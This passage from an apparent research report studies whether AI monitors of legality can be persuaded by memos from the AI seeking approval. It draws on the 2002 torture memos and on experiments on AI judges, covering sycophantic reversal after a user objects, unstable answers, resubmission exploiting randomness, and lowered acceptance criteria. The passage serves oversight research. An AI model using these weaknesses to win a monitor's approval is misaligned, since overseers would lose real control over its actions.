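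A reviewer could have found most of these problems only by doing independent research, and three able lawyers missed the omissions. Chertoff told Yoo that he hadn't checked the legal research and was assuming it was right. Bybee said he read the drafts for logic and only sometimes looked up the cases. Philbin objected to several passages, but he thought the war powers argument was aggressive rather than plainly wrong, and it stayed in.

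### How far one approval traveled

By 2005 the CIA had used its harsh techniques on about thirty prisoners. Until 2004 it relied on the memo written for Abu Zubaydah instead of going back to the Office of Legal Counsel for each new prisoner. The reasoning also spread to the military. *Military Interrogation of Alien Unlawful Combatants Held Outside the United States* (Yoo, 2003), written for the Pentagon's general counsel, reused the earlier general memo almost word for word. This version, which Goldsmith called a "blank check," wasn't limited to particular techniques or to one prisoner.

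The approvals also depended on what the CIA chose to describe. The agency's inspector general later found that its interrogators had waterboarded prisoners quite differently from how the memo assumed. The office also approved sleep deprivation, apparently without asking how the CIA kept prisoners awake for days. When Levin asked in 2004, he learned that prisoners usually stood naked except for a diaper, with their hands chained to the ceiling at head height.

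### Saying no, and what made it possible

Goldsmith had already withdrawn the Pentagon memo when someone leaked the general 2002 memo to the press in June 2004. The White House asked him to reaffirm the general memo, but he refused and decided to withdraw it. He submitted his resignation the next day. He recalled "enormous consternation" among officials, who feared for the whole interrogation program, but the White House didn't fight the withdrawal.

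Several things helped him. He ran the office, so he could withdraw its opinions without asking anyone beneath the attorney general. He hadn't written the memos and had no need to defend them. Philbin and the deputy attorney general, James Comey, agreed with him, and Attorney General John Ashcroft backed him despite being unhappy about it. The inspector general's report had given him facts that didn't come from the people seeking approval, and he had already used it to recommend that the CIA suspend waterboarding. He was also willing to resign. The leak probably mattered too, because it forced the White House to defend the memo in public, but he had withdrawn the Pentagon version without a leak.

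Chertoff's earlier refusal was simpler because the Criminal Division had a settled practice of not promising in advance to overlook possible crimes. He could cite that practice without arguing about the meaning of torture. The FBI also said that its agents wouldn't take part in the harsh interrogations, whether or not other lawyers found them legal.

Goldsmith's refusal changed the reasoning more than the outcome. In July 2004 he told the CIA that it could keep using nine of the ten techniques. In August, Levin, who had undergone waterboarding himself to understand it, called the question close and difficult but allowed the CIA to waterboard a prisoner under stated limits. In December he published a new interpretation of the statute that dropped the organ-failure test. The following May his successor, Steven Bradbury, found thirteen techniques, including waterboarding, lawful when used individually.

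Perhaps those techniques were lawful on narrower grounds and the first memo argued the case poorly. Or perhaps the office kept looking for reasons to approve a program the government badly wanted. Levin said the CIA never pressured him but the White House did push. The record doesn't make clear which explanation is right, but it shows that a reviewer can reject an argument and still approve the action. A test of an AI monitor therefore has to count its decisions as well as its criticisms.

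### The dispute over misconduct

The Justice Department's ethics office concluded that Yoo had intentionally violated his duty to give thorough, objective and candid advice, and that Bybee had recklessly disregarded the same duty. It planned to notify their state bars, which could have led to disbarment.

Both men said that nobody had pressured them and that the memo gave their honest view. Bybee added that lawyers may properly extend existing law to new situations. The investigators agreed, but said that a lawyer giving advice must tell the client when he is doing so. Two law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, defended the memo in 2004 as dispassionate legal analysis that properly left moral questions aside. Some later court decisions also helped the memo's case. In 2003, for example, an appeals court overturned one of the findings of torture that the investigators cited as contradicting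 the memo, because the treatment hadn't been extreme enough. The two men couldn't have known that in 2002, but the ruling suggests that their view that only extreme treatment counts as torture wasn't absurd.

In a letter about their concerns with the draft report, Mukasey and Filip (2009), then the attorney general and his deputy, noted that department practice let accused lawyers contest such findings before any referral to a bar. The objections went to David Margolis, an associate deputy attorney general. He overturned the finding in *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct* (2010), holding that the ethics office hadn't shown that the two men violated a known and unambiguous standard. According to the ACLU's *DOJ Memo from David Margolis to the AG* (2010), he also refused to authorize any referral to the bars.

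Margolis found that Yoo and Bybee had shown poor judgment, overstated how certain their conclusions were and given too little space to opposing arguments. Mother Jones' *OPR* (2010) reports that he considered it a "close question" whether Yoo had given misleading advice intentionally or recklessly. *Justice Department will not punish Yoo* (2010) stresses that he thought the ethics office had held the two men to too high a standard. That is different from finding that they had met the standard expected of the department's lawyers. Goldsmith, who had withdrawn the work, told Margolis he had never thought it amounted to misconduct.

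I think the exchange about the Israeli decision is the best evidence of legal rationalization, because it shows a lawyer looking for support after he knew what he wanted to conclude. It comes from comments on a draft, and there is no sign of it in the finished memo. Even with the drafts, many interviews and several years of work, senior lawyers in one department couldn't agree on whether the authors had acted in bad faith. An AI monitor with a few pages and a deadline would probably do worse. It has a better chance of correctly judging whether the proposed action is lawful than whether the agent believes its own memo.

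### When an official opinion settles the question

Persuading a reviewer matters only if the reviewer is free to disagree. *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), President Trump's order of February 18, makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties." No employee may present a contrary interpretation as the position of the United States without permission.

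The government reasons that voters elect the president and the constitution gives him the executive power, so officials who use that power should answer to him. The order criticizes earlier presidents for letting independent regulatory agencies operate with little supervision, and it aims at a single, consistent application of federal law. This reasoning has some merit, because an executive branch in which every clerk followed their own reading of the law would be hard to run and hard to hold responsible. The principle is also not entirely new, since Office of Legal Counsel opinions already bound the executive branch in 2002.

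But such a rule prevents a legality monitor from judging whether an order is legal, which is its purpose. If the serving AI attaches an official opinion, the monitor can check that the opinion is genuine and that the facts match, but not whether the opinion is right. Even complete resistance to persuasion would therefore not make the monitor any slower to approve the order.

It is less clear whether the 2025 order would apply to an AI monitor. The order covers "employees," which includes the officials who buy, configure and supervise the software but not the software itself. It also requires the government to apply it consistently with existing law, and it doesn't bind the courts, so a monitor outside the executive branch could still disagree. A monitor inside the executive branch might at least record an objection, because the order restricts what employees present as the official position,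 not every doubt they raise.

### The boat strikes and the Pentagon's chatbot

In September 2025 the US military began destroying boats that it said were carrying drugs from Latin America, killing the people aboard. The administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels, which it had designated as terrorist organizations, and that it could lawfully treat the crews as enemy fighters. The Office of Legal Counsel supported the strikes in a classified opinion. *The Washington Post* reported that the opinion also said the personnel involved wouldn't face prosecution. The CIA had wanted a similar assurance in 2002.

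Critics, including the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, answered that drug smuggling is a crime rather than an armed attack, and that killing suspects who pose no immediate threat is unlawful. Much of the dispute is about whether there is an armed conflict, in which the military may target enemy fighters. Otherwise, the crews are criminal suspects, whom the government would normally have to arrest. A monitor that took the president's word that there is an armed conflict would fairly easily accept the rest of the argument.

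NBC News reported that the senior military lawyer at the command responsible for the region had doubted the legality of the strikes before they began, and that higher officials, including some at the Office of Legal Counsel, overruled him. The Pentagon denied that any of its lawyers who knew about the operations had raised such concerns. If the report is accurate, the lawyer, unlike Goldsmith, had no authority over the opinion that counted.

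In December 2025, the Pentagon gave its staff a chatbot built on Google's Gemini model. According to press reports, a user soon described a scenario in which a commander orders a second strike to kill two survivors clinging to the wreckage of a suspected drug boat. The chatbot answered that the order was clearly illegal and that service members would have to disobey it. The scenario closely resembled accounts of the first boat strike, on September 2. The White House maintained that the admiral who ordered the second attack that day had acted within his authority and the law.

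This is a single anecdote about a hypothetical, and the user chose the facts. Defenders of the real strike disputed some of those facts, including whether the survivors were out of the fight. The chatbot also had no power to block anything. Still, it applied a rule written plainly in military manuals, and no official opinion kept it from doing so. A more useful test would be to give the same model the government's best legal argument and see whether its answer changed.

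### Who decides what "all lawful use" means

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put terms allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic wanted to keep two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that today's models aren't reliable enough for such weapons and that surveillance law hasn't caught up with what AI can do with data the government can legally buy.

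The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in either use, and that a private company shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. In late February the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued. OpenAI accepted a contract for all lawful purposes and said its terms and technical safeguards protected similar limits.

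The Pentagon's argument is strong, because nobody elected Anthropic. But a contract that permits every lawful use is only as strict as the body that decides what is lawful. If the CIA had held such a contract in August 2002, the Office of Legal Counsel's memos would have allowed waterboarding under it. A fixed ban on a particular use doesn't change with each new legal opinion, although it can also block actions that are lawful and justified.

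### Where the comparison breaks down

A human lawyer who approves a crime may lose his license or reputation, or feel guilty, and one who refuses can resign to make his objection credible. These considerations clearly influenced some of the people discussed here, but their effect shouldn't be overstated. Yoo and Bybee were not referred to the bar in the end, and Bybee became a federal judge. An AI monitor has no career to protect, so it has one less reason to resist its superiors, but also one less reason to please them.

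Researchers can also run experiments on an AI monitor that nobody could run on the Justice Department. Before anyone relies on the model, they can show it the same order a thousand times, with and without the legal argument, and count how often its decision changes. Nobody can test how Chertoff would have responded in July 2002 to a memo that discussed *Youngstown*.

However, using copies of one model in different offices has a drawback. In 2002 the CIA dealt with separate offices, and the Criminal Division and the FBI each refused something that the Office of Legal Counsel was willing to support. If a government used the same model in all three offices, they might all make the same mistake.

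We can't estimate an error rate for either kind of reviewer from the human record, because most legal advice inside governments stays private, including refusals that end a plan before anyone writes a memo. The interrogation memos became famous because someone leaked them and investigators then spent years examining them.

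## Experiments with AI models deciding legal disputes

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct test of how a legal memo from the AI agent seeking approval affects an AI monitor's rulings on whether orders are lawful. Such a test would compare the monitor's rulings with and without the memo. It would count the false approvals the memo caused on unlawful orders and the false refusals it prevented on lawful ones.

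Kolt and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that earlier evaluations had mostly measured the raw legal ability of AI models. They suggested that researchers could also test whether and how AI systems ask about the legality of proposed actions. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a review of AI systems that grade other AI systems, suggests an experiment closer to the subject of this report. Researchers could extend AgentsCourt, an existing simulation in which AI agents play prosecution, defense and judge, so that one agent slips a fallacious argument into a legal case and the judge agent has to work out whether the reasoning holds.

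*An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes an AI compliance checker for Canada and Quebec that scores a text against thirteen legal instruments and sends the worst cases to a human. On the paper's test set, it separated every conforming text from every non-conforming one, and its scores stayed stable when the same query was repeated. This is encouraging for clear cases, but the perfect separation may also mean that few of the texts were close calls. Another limitation is that the checker assesses texts, while a legality monitor would have to judge an agent's plans.

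The closest published work gives AI judges real legal disputes and varies who argues them.

### Fifteen appeals that divided the judges

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) set out to measure how persuadable AI models are when they act as judges.

The experiment used hard cases, because a competent judge should decide an easy one correctly whatever the lawyers say. It used fifteen appeals in which at least one judge had dissented: five from the US federal courts of appeals, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales and five from the Irish Supreme Court. OpenAI's o1 model summarized each case in three paragraphs of facts and two of legal argument.

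Suttle and Lillis chose GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as advocates because early trials suggested that they differed in skill. Each had to write the strongest argument it could for one party, in no more than 300 words, while staying honest and faithful to the facts. For each side of each case, an advocate wrote five arguments knowing only the facts and the central legal question, and five more after reading a summary of what the parties had argued in the real case. Each advocate wrote 300 arguments, for a total of 1,200.

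The judges were twenty AI set-ups, most of them in pairs that used the same model with different amounts of step-by-step reasoning. In each trial, a judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates, then named the party that should win. The main experiment produced about 24,000 rulings, and Suttle and Lillis discarded only 35 because the judge hadn't clearly named a winner.

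### Measuring what a better advocate is worth

Nobody can say for certain who should have won a split appeal, so Suttle and Lillis couldn't count wrong answers. They looked at which advocate won instead. Since they assigned advocates to sides at random, no advocate had the better cases on average, and a judge that ignored the arguments would let each one win about half the time. For any two advocates, they define a judge's pairwise persuadability as

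p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the number of trials each advocate won against the other and n is the number of trials between them. If GPT-5.1 beats GPT-4o in 75 trials out of 100, the score is |75 − 25| / 200 = 0.25. A score of 0 means that the two did equally well, and 0.5 means that one of them won every time.

Across all pairs of advocates, the judges scored between 0.08 and about 0.20, meaning that the better advocate won 58 to 70 percent of the time on average. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.41, or win rates of 63 to just over 90 percent. Every judge was persuadable to a statistically significant degree. The large proprietary models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) were less persuadable than most, but the strongest advocate still beat the weakest in roughly 66 to 79 percent of their trials.

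A judge can score low because it holds to its own view of the law or because it can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. A judge that tossed a coin, for example, would score zero. GPT-5-nano, a small model, had the lowest average score when set to do minimal reasoning. To distinguish between the two explanations, Suttle and Lillis checked whether each judge consistently favored one party in a given case, whoever argued it. In the trials where the advocates knew only the facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a significant preference in thirteen of the fifteen cases, and GPT-5-nano in eight. The large models seem to have had views of their own, while GPT-5-nano was partly guessing.

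Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments made this clearer. Suttle and Lillis reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 this way, although no court would treat the order on the page as legally relevant. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning changed its ruling in 58 percent of trials, about what a coin would do. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which stood in for Gemini 3 Pro after Google withdrew the older model, changed its ruling in 11 percent. The other large proprietary models changed theirs in 14 to 18 percent. Some judges also leaned consistently toward whichever party came first or second. (The paper's text counts eight set-ups with this bias, but its table supports only seven.)

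### Hearing from one side only

A smaller set of trials put the judges in the position of a monitor doing one-sided review. Suttle and Lillis first asked each judge to decide the case from the facts and the legal question alone, then showed it an argument for the opposite result. GPT-5.1, the most persuasive advocate in the main experiment, wrote all of these arguments.

They did this in two ways. In the fresh-start version, the judge saw the facts and the one-sided argument, with no mention of its earlier ruling. In the other, the conversation contained the judge's earlier ruling and a reply from the user arguing against it. The table shows the percentage of rulings that changed in eight of the twenty set-ups, with the order-reversal results for comparison.

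| Judge | Order of arguments reversed | One side only, fresh start | One side only, earlier ruling shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 11 | 7 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 18 | 11 | 55 |
| GPT-5.1, more reasoning | 17 | 17 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, more reasoning | 22 | 44 | 75 |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning version | 24 | 74 | 46 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35 | 75 | 90 |
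| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58 | 82 | 77 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 26 | 93 | 69 |

With a fresh start, the large proprietary models changed their ruling in 7 to 19 percent of trials. The two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 29 and 44 percent, and every other set-up did so in at least 70 percent. Most of the models in this last group are small, but Suttle and Lillis do not classify DeepSeek and Qwen3-32B as small. More reasoning helped only slightly and inconsistently.

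Suttle and Lillis expect users of legal decision tools to prefer models that anyone can download, partly because running a model on their own machines is more secure. A government might well prefer such a model as a monitor that reads secret plans, for the same reason. In these trials, however, every downloadable model reversed its decision in more than 70 percent of cases after reading a single page of argument.

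Some rulings would have changed without any argument. With no arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer in 92 percent of trials, so two runs of the same question would disagree 8 to 15 percent of the time, depending on whether the unusual answers are concentrated in a few cases. When given an argument, Gemini changed its ruling 7 percent of the time, which is no higher than that range, so the argument had no visible effect. The reasoning version of DeepSeek gave its usual answer in 88 percent of trials without arguments, so two runs would disagree 12 to 21 percent of the time. It changed its ruling 74 percent of the time when given an argument, so most of those changes must be due to persuasion.

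The Claude models were the exception in the last column. Their percentages were higher when the conversation contained their earlier ruling than with a fresh start. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 11 to 55 percent, and its low-reasoning version from 18 to 66 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 44 to 75 percent, and from 29 to 88 percent without reasoning. GPT-5.1's percentage fell slightly, as it does for people who have already committed to an answer.

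Suttle and Lillis attribute the Claude result to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which can come from training a model to be helpful. That seems plausible, since a user who argues against a ruling makes it obvious what he wants. But they didn't test this explanation separately, and the two versions also differ in whether the argument is part of a case file or an objection from the user.

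The fresh start resembles a serving AI's first submission. The other version resembles the serving AI's reply to a refusal, when the monitor can still see the earlier exchange. A developer who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 only on first submissions would conclude that it was hard to sway, and would not see that one reply overturned more than half of its rulings in the other version.

Sycophancy should matter less when two parties argue, because agreeing with one means disagreeing with the other. The results fit this, but they don't show how much a second advocate would help. The two-sided score compares one advocate with another, while the one-sided figures compare a ruling before and after an argument, so we can't subtract one from the other. Debate experiments, which have known right answers, test the effect of a second advocate more directly.

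### Legal content or style

The changed rulings would be less worrying if the judges had learned some law from an advocate. Suttle and Lillis checked this by comparing the arguments written with and without the summary of the real case. If content mattered most, the summary should have helped weaker advocates catch up and made the choice of advocate matter less. The choice did matter less with the summary for fourteen of the twenty judges, but the differences were small and none was statistically significant.

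They also had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself, with only one copy having read the summary. The informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, which is unlikely to be chance, though only one result was significant on its own. In that match-up, the informed copy of GPT-4o won 68 percent of trials before a DeepSeek judge. Good legal points seem to help, but probably not by much.

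A comparison of countries also suggests that the AI judges respond to legal substance where they know enough law to assess it. AI models tend to know more American law than Irish law, and advocates mattered more in the American cases in 34 of 40 comparisons. Style alone would not obviously explain why. But with only five cases per country, the pattern could come from the particular cases, and it was statistically significant for fewer than a third of the set-ups.

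Suttle and Lillis then asked two law graduates to read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and pick the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of the 180, for a kappa of 0.116, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This supports O'Keefe and colleagues' point that rating the quality of a brief or memo is inherently subjective. It also makes it hard to tell whether the AI judges' decisions reflected the quality of the arguments or just some other preference.

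Both graduates, like the AI judges, ranked GPT-5.1 highest. But neither graduate ranked GPT-4o lowest, while the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The AI judges must have been responding to something that the graduates didn't care about, perhaps a legal weakness that two recent graduates missed or a feature of the writing unrelated to law. Experienced judges might have been better arbiters, and Suttle and Lillis suggest comparing the models with them in future work.

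### What the persuasion trials leave untested

Appeal judges disagreed about all fifteen cases in these trials, so a model that changes its ruling may have moved from one defensible answer to another rather than made an error. Suttle and Lillis therefore decline to say how persuadable a judge should be, which they call ultimately a political question. They didn't choose any of the cases as an example of a clearly unlawful order, so the trials can't measure how often a model would wrongly approve one.

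There is no human baseline either. Good barristers presumably win more than half their cases before human judges too, and nobody knows how a panel of appeal judges would score on the same measure, so the 7 to 19 percent for the large models could be better or worse than human performance.

The set-up also differs from a monitor's in ways that could make a monitor either easier or harder to persuade. The advocates wrote short, honest arguments and could not learn from the judge's earlier rulings, whereas training might adapt a serving AI to its monitor over thousands of submissions. But the judges could not look up the law, ask for records or send the case to a human. They also had to pick one of two parties, while a monitor can start from a presumption against acting. A good monitor would require a stronger case for freezing an opposition party's accounts than for leaving them alone.

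Hernandez Delgado describes experiments on plainly unlawful orders, in which eight models received 322 prompts written to elicit violations of the laws of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 percent of the prompts, and the best refused over 98 percent. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests models in simulated military decisions, found almost no other published work that explicitly evaluated models against the laws of war.

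Models mostly refuse when someone openly asks for a war crime, and many of them change sides when given a good argument on a question that divides appeal judges. Neither set of experiments covers the cases in between, where legal rationalization is a threat. We can't assume that a model's refusal rate in those cases falls between the two, because a rationalizing memo is written to make a clear crime look like a question that divides judges.

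### The same question, asked twenty times

A monitor can also reverse its decision without receiving any new argument. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) summarized 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented, with equally strong arguments for each side. They asked three leading models of 2024 each question twenty times in identical words, with the models' randomness setting at zero.

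Claude 3.5 Sonnet ruled for different parties on different runs in 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o in 43 percent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 50.4 percent. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, did so on 14 of the 50 questions it received, though its randomness setting couldn't be changed.

A legal expert then read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently. One case depended on whether a limit on commercial speech was wider than necessary, and the models found that it was in some runs but not in others. A supervisor who checked a monitor's rulings by reading its reasons would therefore have found nothing wrong with either answer. At least in hard cases, a well-reasoned approval is weak evidence that the monitor would approve the same plan again.

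Random variation in a monitor's decisions can also be mistaken for the effect of persuasion. Suppose a monitor would approve a certain plan in 6 runs out of 20. If it sees the identical submission three times, the chance of at least one approval is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. Someone who looked only at the last submission might attribute an approval to the memo. Any experiment on persuasion therefore needs a comparison group in which the monitor rereads the same file with no new argument.

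The models agreed with the real outcomes about as often as guessing would. GPT-4o agreed with the court 53.9 percent of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 52.9 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 46.4 percent. These cases were hard to predict, because the real judges split on every one and the summaries gave no hint of who had won. The results still cast doubt on whether an AI could decide what is lawful by predicting the courts, at least on questions this close.

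The three models agreed with each other much more often, in 70 to 79 percent of runs. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have tilted toward one side, or that the models learned from similar legal texts. If the second explanation is right, a government that used monitors from three different developers would find them less independent than it expected. But the models mostly gave unstable answers to different questions, so a second monitor might catch a random reversal by the first more easily than a mistake that both learned from the same sources.

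These models are old now, and the closest thing to a retest is the set of no-argument runs by Suttle and Lillis. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer in 95 to 97 percent of trials, and GPT-5.1 did so in 89 to 93 percent. The answers seem fairly stable, but the runs cover fifteen cases. Comparing these figures with the older ones can't show how much the models have improved, because the new figures measure the share of runs that gave the usual answer, while the older ones measure the share of questions with any disagreement.

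Models seem to answer easier questions more consistently. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports five experiments in which models judged whether someone had broken a rule. At least some models responded to the rule's wording and purpose much as people do, and kept doing so when the researchers changed irrelevant parts of the instructions. A monitor's stability on everyday rules may therefore be weak evidence of its stability when a serving AI presents a dispute as a hard case.

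### A legal exam with a human committee and an AI examiner

None of these studies had an agreed right answer. A Polish experiment came closer, because experienced adjudicators and an AI marked the same documents. Poland's National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts, and candidates for membership sit an exam in which they write a judgment on a set of facts. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three models sit the 2025 exam under the same time limits as human candidates. Unlike the human candidates, the models could search a database of statutes and past rulings.

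The official committee failed all three. Karp and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to examine the judgments, giving it the committee's marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Judgment written by | Committee, total out of 100 | GPT-4o, total out of 100 | Committee, use of legal provisions out of 30 | GPT-4o, use of legal provisions out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
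| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee and GPT-4o roughly agreed on the language of the better texts but disagreed about the law. The committee found citations of articles that don't exist, real provisions applied to the wrong points and, in the judgment GPT-4.1 wrote, a legal problem that wasn't in the facts. GPT-4o gave all three judgments nearly full marks for legal provisions. It also barely distinguished GPT-4.1's polished document from Bielik's, which the committee thought resembled a draft outline.

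This is the closest thing to a measured false approval in a legal setting. The AI reviewer, GPT-4o, approved bad legal reasoning written by other AI models even though it had the right answer available. The committee members said the judgments had looked legally valid to them too at first glance, an effect that Karp and colleagues call "deceptive plausibility." They noticed the flaws when they read more closely, but GPT-4o apparently didn't.

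This evidence is limited to three texts about one case, and the only AI examiner was GPT-4o, a 2024 model given a single set of instructions. Nobody wrote the judgments to win its approval, so the results show how an AI reviewer can miss bad law, but not how it responds to deliberate advocacy. A newer model that checked every citation against the statute book would probably have caught the invented articles.

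In the same project, GPT-4.1 was very good at the routine parts of the job. On 101 cases that a researcher had checked by hand, it was almost 99 percent accurate on yes-or-no questions about formal requirements and about 98 percent accurate on details such as dates, fees and deadlines. A monitor could probably be trusted to notice that a ministry missed a deadline before it could be trusted to notice that the ministry misread a statute.

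### Precedent, sympathy and prestige

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. It simulates an appeal in a war crimes case and varies how sympathetic the defendant appears and whether the lower court followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and hardly at all to sympathy. The bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton noted that this made it decide much as law students do. Posner and Saran consider this a weakness, because they think human judges are right to depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome.

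The result implies both a benefit and a risk for a legality monitor. A reviewer that ignores sympathy is harder to sway with an emotional appeal. But one that gives precedent great weight depends on seeing the right precedents, and a one-sided memo can leave out the decision that matters.

Emotional appeals can backfire. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in controversial American criminal cases, making 432,000 decisions in total. Wu varied the defendant's background and courtroom statement while keeping the facts of each case fixed. An emotional statement sometimes led to a harsher verdict, perhaps because the simulated jurors took it as a sign of guilt or inconsistency. The jurors' assigned political views also strongly affected how severe they were, so instructions about what kind of judge to be can matter as well as the arguments.

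A monitor might also defer to whoever signed the order. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested for a halo effect, in which a person's prestige influences a judgment about something else. The models showed a weaker halo effect than people do, which is mildly reassuring, but the results varied considerably between models and between runs of the same model.

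Wu's study, from September 2026, is the most recent of these, but it measures the severity of verdicts, not whether a reviewer would allow an unlawful action. Nobody seems to have repeated the one-sided trials on any model released after Gemini 3.1 Pro. The large models resisted one-sided arguments much better than the small ones, so newer models may well do better. But newer models may also write better arguments than GPT-5.1, the most persuasive advocate in these trials, which wrote 300 words at a time.

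## Experiments with AI judges outside law

The legal trials could show that an argument had changed a judge's ruling, but usually not that the new ruling was wrong. Questions with known answers avoid this problem. If an AI judge rejects a wrong answer without an explanation but accepts it with one, the explanation probably caused the error.

### One answer, several explanations

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment of this kind with questions about images. The main set had 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make AI models describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question once, getting 84 right and 96 wrong.

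Fourteen AI judges then rated the answer on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct." They saw the image and the question but were not told the right answer. Cai and colleagues varied only the text that came with the answer. The table counts both "incorrect" ratings as rejections and averages over the judges.

| Text that came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Right answers rejected (%) |
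|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 23.3 |
| Plain justification | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6 | 11.7 |
| Deliberately persuasive text | 29.9 | 12.6 |
| Empty text | 45.5 | 25.1 |
| Reasoning about a different question | 74.5 | 54.0 |

The judges' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.7 percentage points when the answers came with a plain justification, 13.8 points with a reasoning trace, and 12.5 points with persuasive text. Even when a judge had called an answer "definitely incorrect" without seeing an explanation, it accepted the same answer 36 to 39 percent of the time once a plausible explanation was added.

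For the plain justification, GPT-5.4 mini received the answer and had to explain why it was correct, whether or not it was. Of the three kinds of text, this is the closest to a legal rationalization, because the writer starts from a chosen conclusion. The reasoning trace is what the model wrote while working out its answer, so a trace that leads to a wrong answer is more like an honest mistake. For the persuasive text, the model had to rewrite the trace to make a reader more likely to accept the answer.

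The near-equal results suggest that an AI can mislead a judge without intending to persuade it. A ministry's AI that sincerely misread an emergency statute might mislead its monitor about as much as one that set out to do so. A filter for pushy language wouldn't help much. Cai and colleagues tested 41 styles of persuasive writing and had other models rate how rhetorical each was. The ratings did not correlate with how much the judges' rejections fell.

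Skill in argument can still matter. The writer in this experiment followed a single instruction and never learned from the judges' decisions. In Suttle and Lillis's legal trials, the choice of advocate clearly mattered, though each advocate there had an opponent.

### Telling a lower standard from worse judgment

An AI judge may accept more wrong answers because it has become worse at distinguishing them from right ones, or because it has lowered its threshold for accepting any answer. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, measures these two effects separately.

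Imagine that each answer looks more or less right to the judge, and that the judge accepts it if it looks right enough. Right answers tend to look better than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups. The acceptance criterion, written c, is where the judge draws the line. With CRR for the share of wrong answers that the judge correctly rejects and IRR for the share of right answers that it incorrectly rejects, Cai and colleagues define them as

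d′ = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = ½[z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It gives 0 for 50 percent, about 1 for 84 percent and about −1 for 16 percent. A higher d′ means better judgment, and a lower c means the judge is more inclined to accept.

With no explanation, the averages in the table give

d′ = −0.192 − (−0.729) ≈ 0.54

c = ½(−0.192 − 0.729) ≈ −0.46

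With a plain justification they give

d′ = −0.533 − (−1.146) ≈ 0.61

c = ½(−0.533 − 1.146) ≈ −0.84

The criterion moved a long way toward acceptance, while discriminability hardly changed. Cai and colleagues got a similar result when they calculated the changes separately for each judge, with averages of −0.39 for the criterion and +0.04 for discriminability. The change in the criterion is statistically clear. The confidence interval for the change in discriminability runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so the explanations may have somewhat improved or worsened the judges' discrimination.

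Accuracy alone would have hidden most of this. It fell by less than two points overall, because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that, in general, two models can be equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones but have very different criteria for accepting an answer, and so need different remedies. A monitor with poor discriminability needs more legal ability or better information, while one with a lax criterion needs to demand more before it approves.

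### A thousand orders

The gap between accuracy and safety widens when few orders are unlawful. Suppose a monitor reviews 1,000 orders, 20 of them unlawful. These numbers and the error rates in the table are invented.

| | Without memos | With memos |
|---|---|---|
| False approval rate | 10% | 23% |
| False refusal rate | 10% | 5% |
| Unlawful orders approved, of 20 | 2 | 4.6 |
| Lawful orders refused, of 980 | 98 | 49 |
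| Correct decisions, of 1,000 | 900 | 946.4 |

When the serving AI starts attaching memos, the number of unlawful orders that get through more than doubles, even though accuracy rises from 90 percent to about 94.6 percent. An official who looked only at accuracy would think the memos had improved the monitor. In signal detection terms, the criterion falls by about 0.45, the average shift Cai and colleagues found with reasoning traces, and discriminability falls from 2.56 to 2.38.

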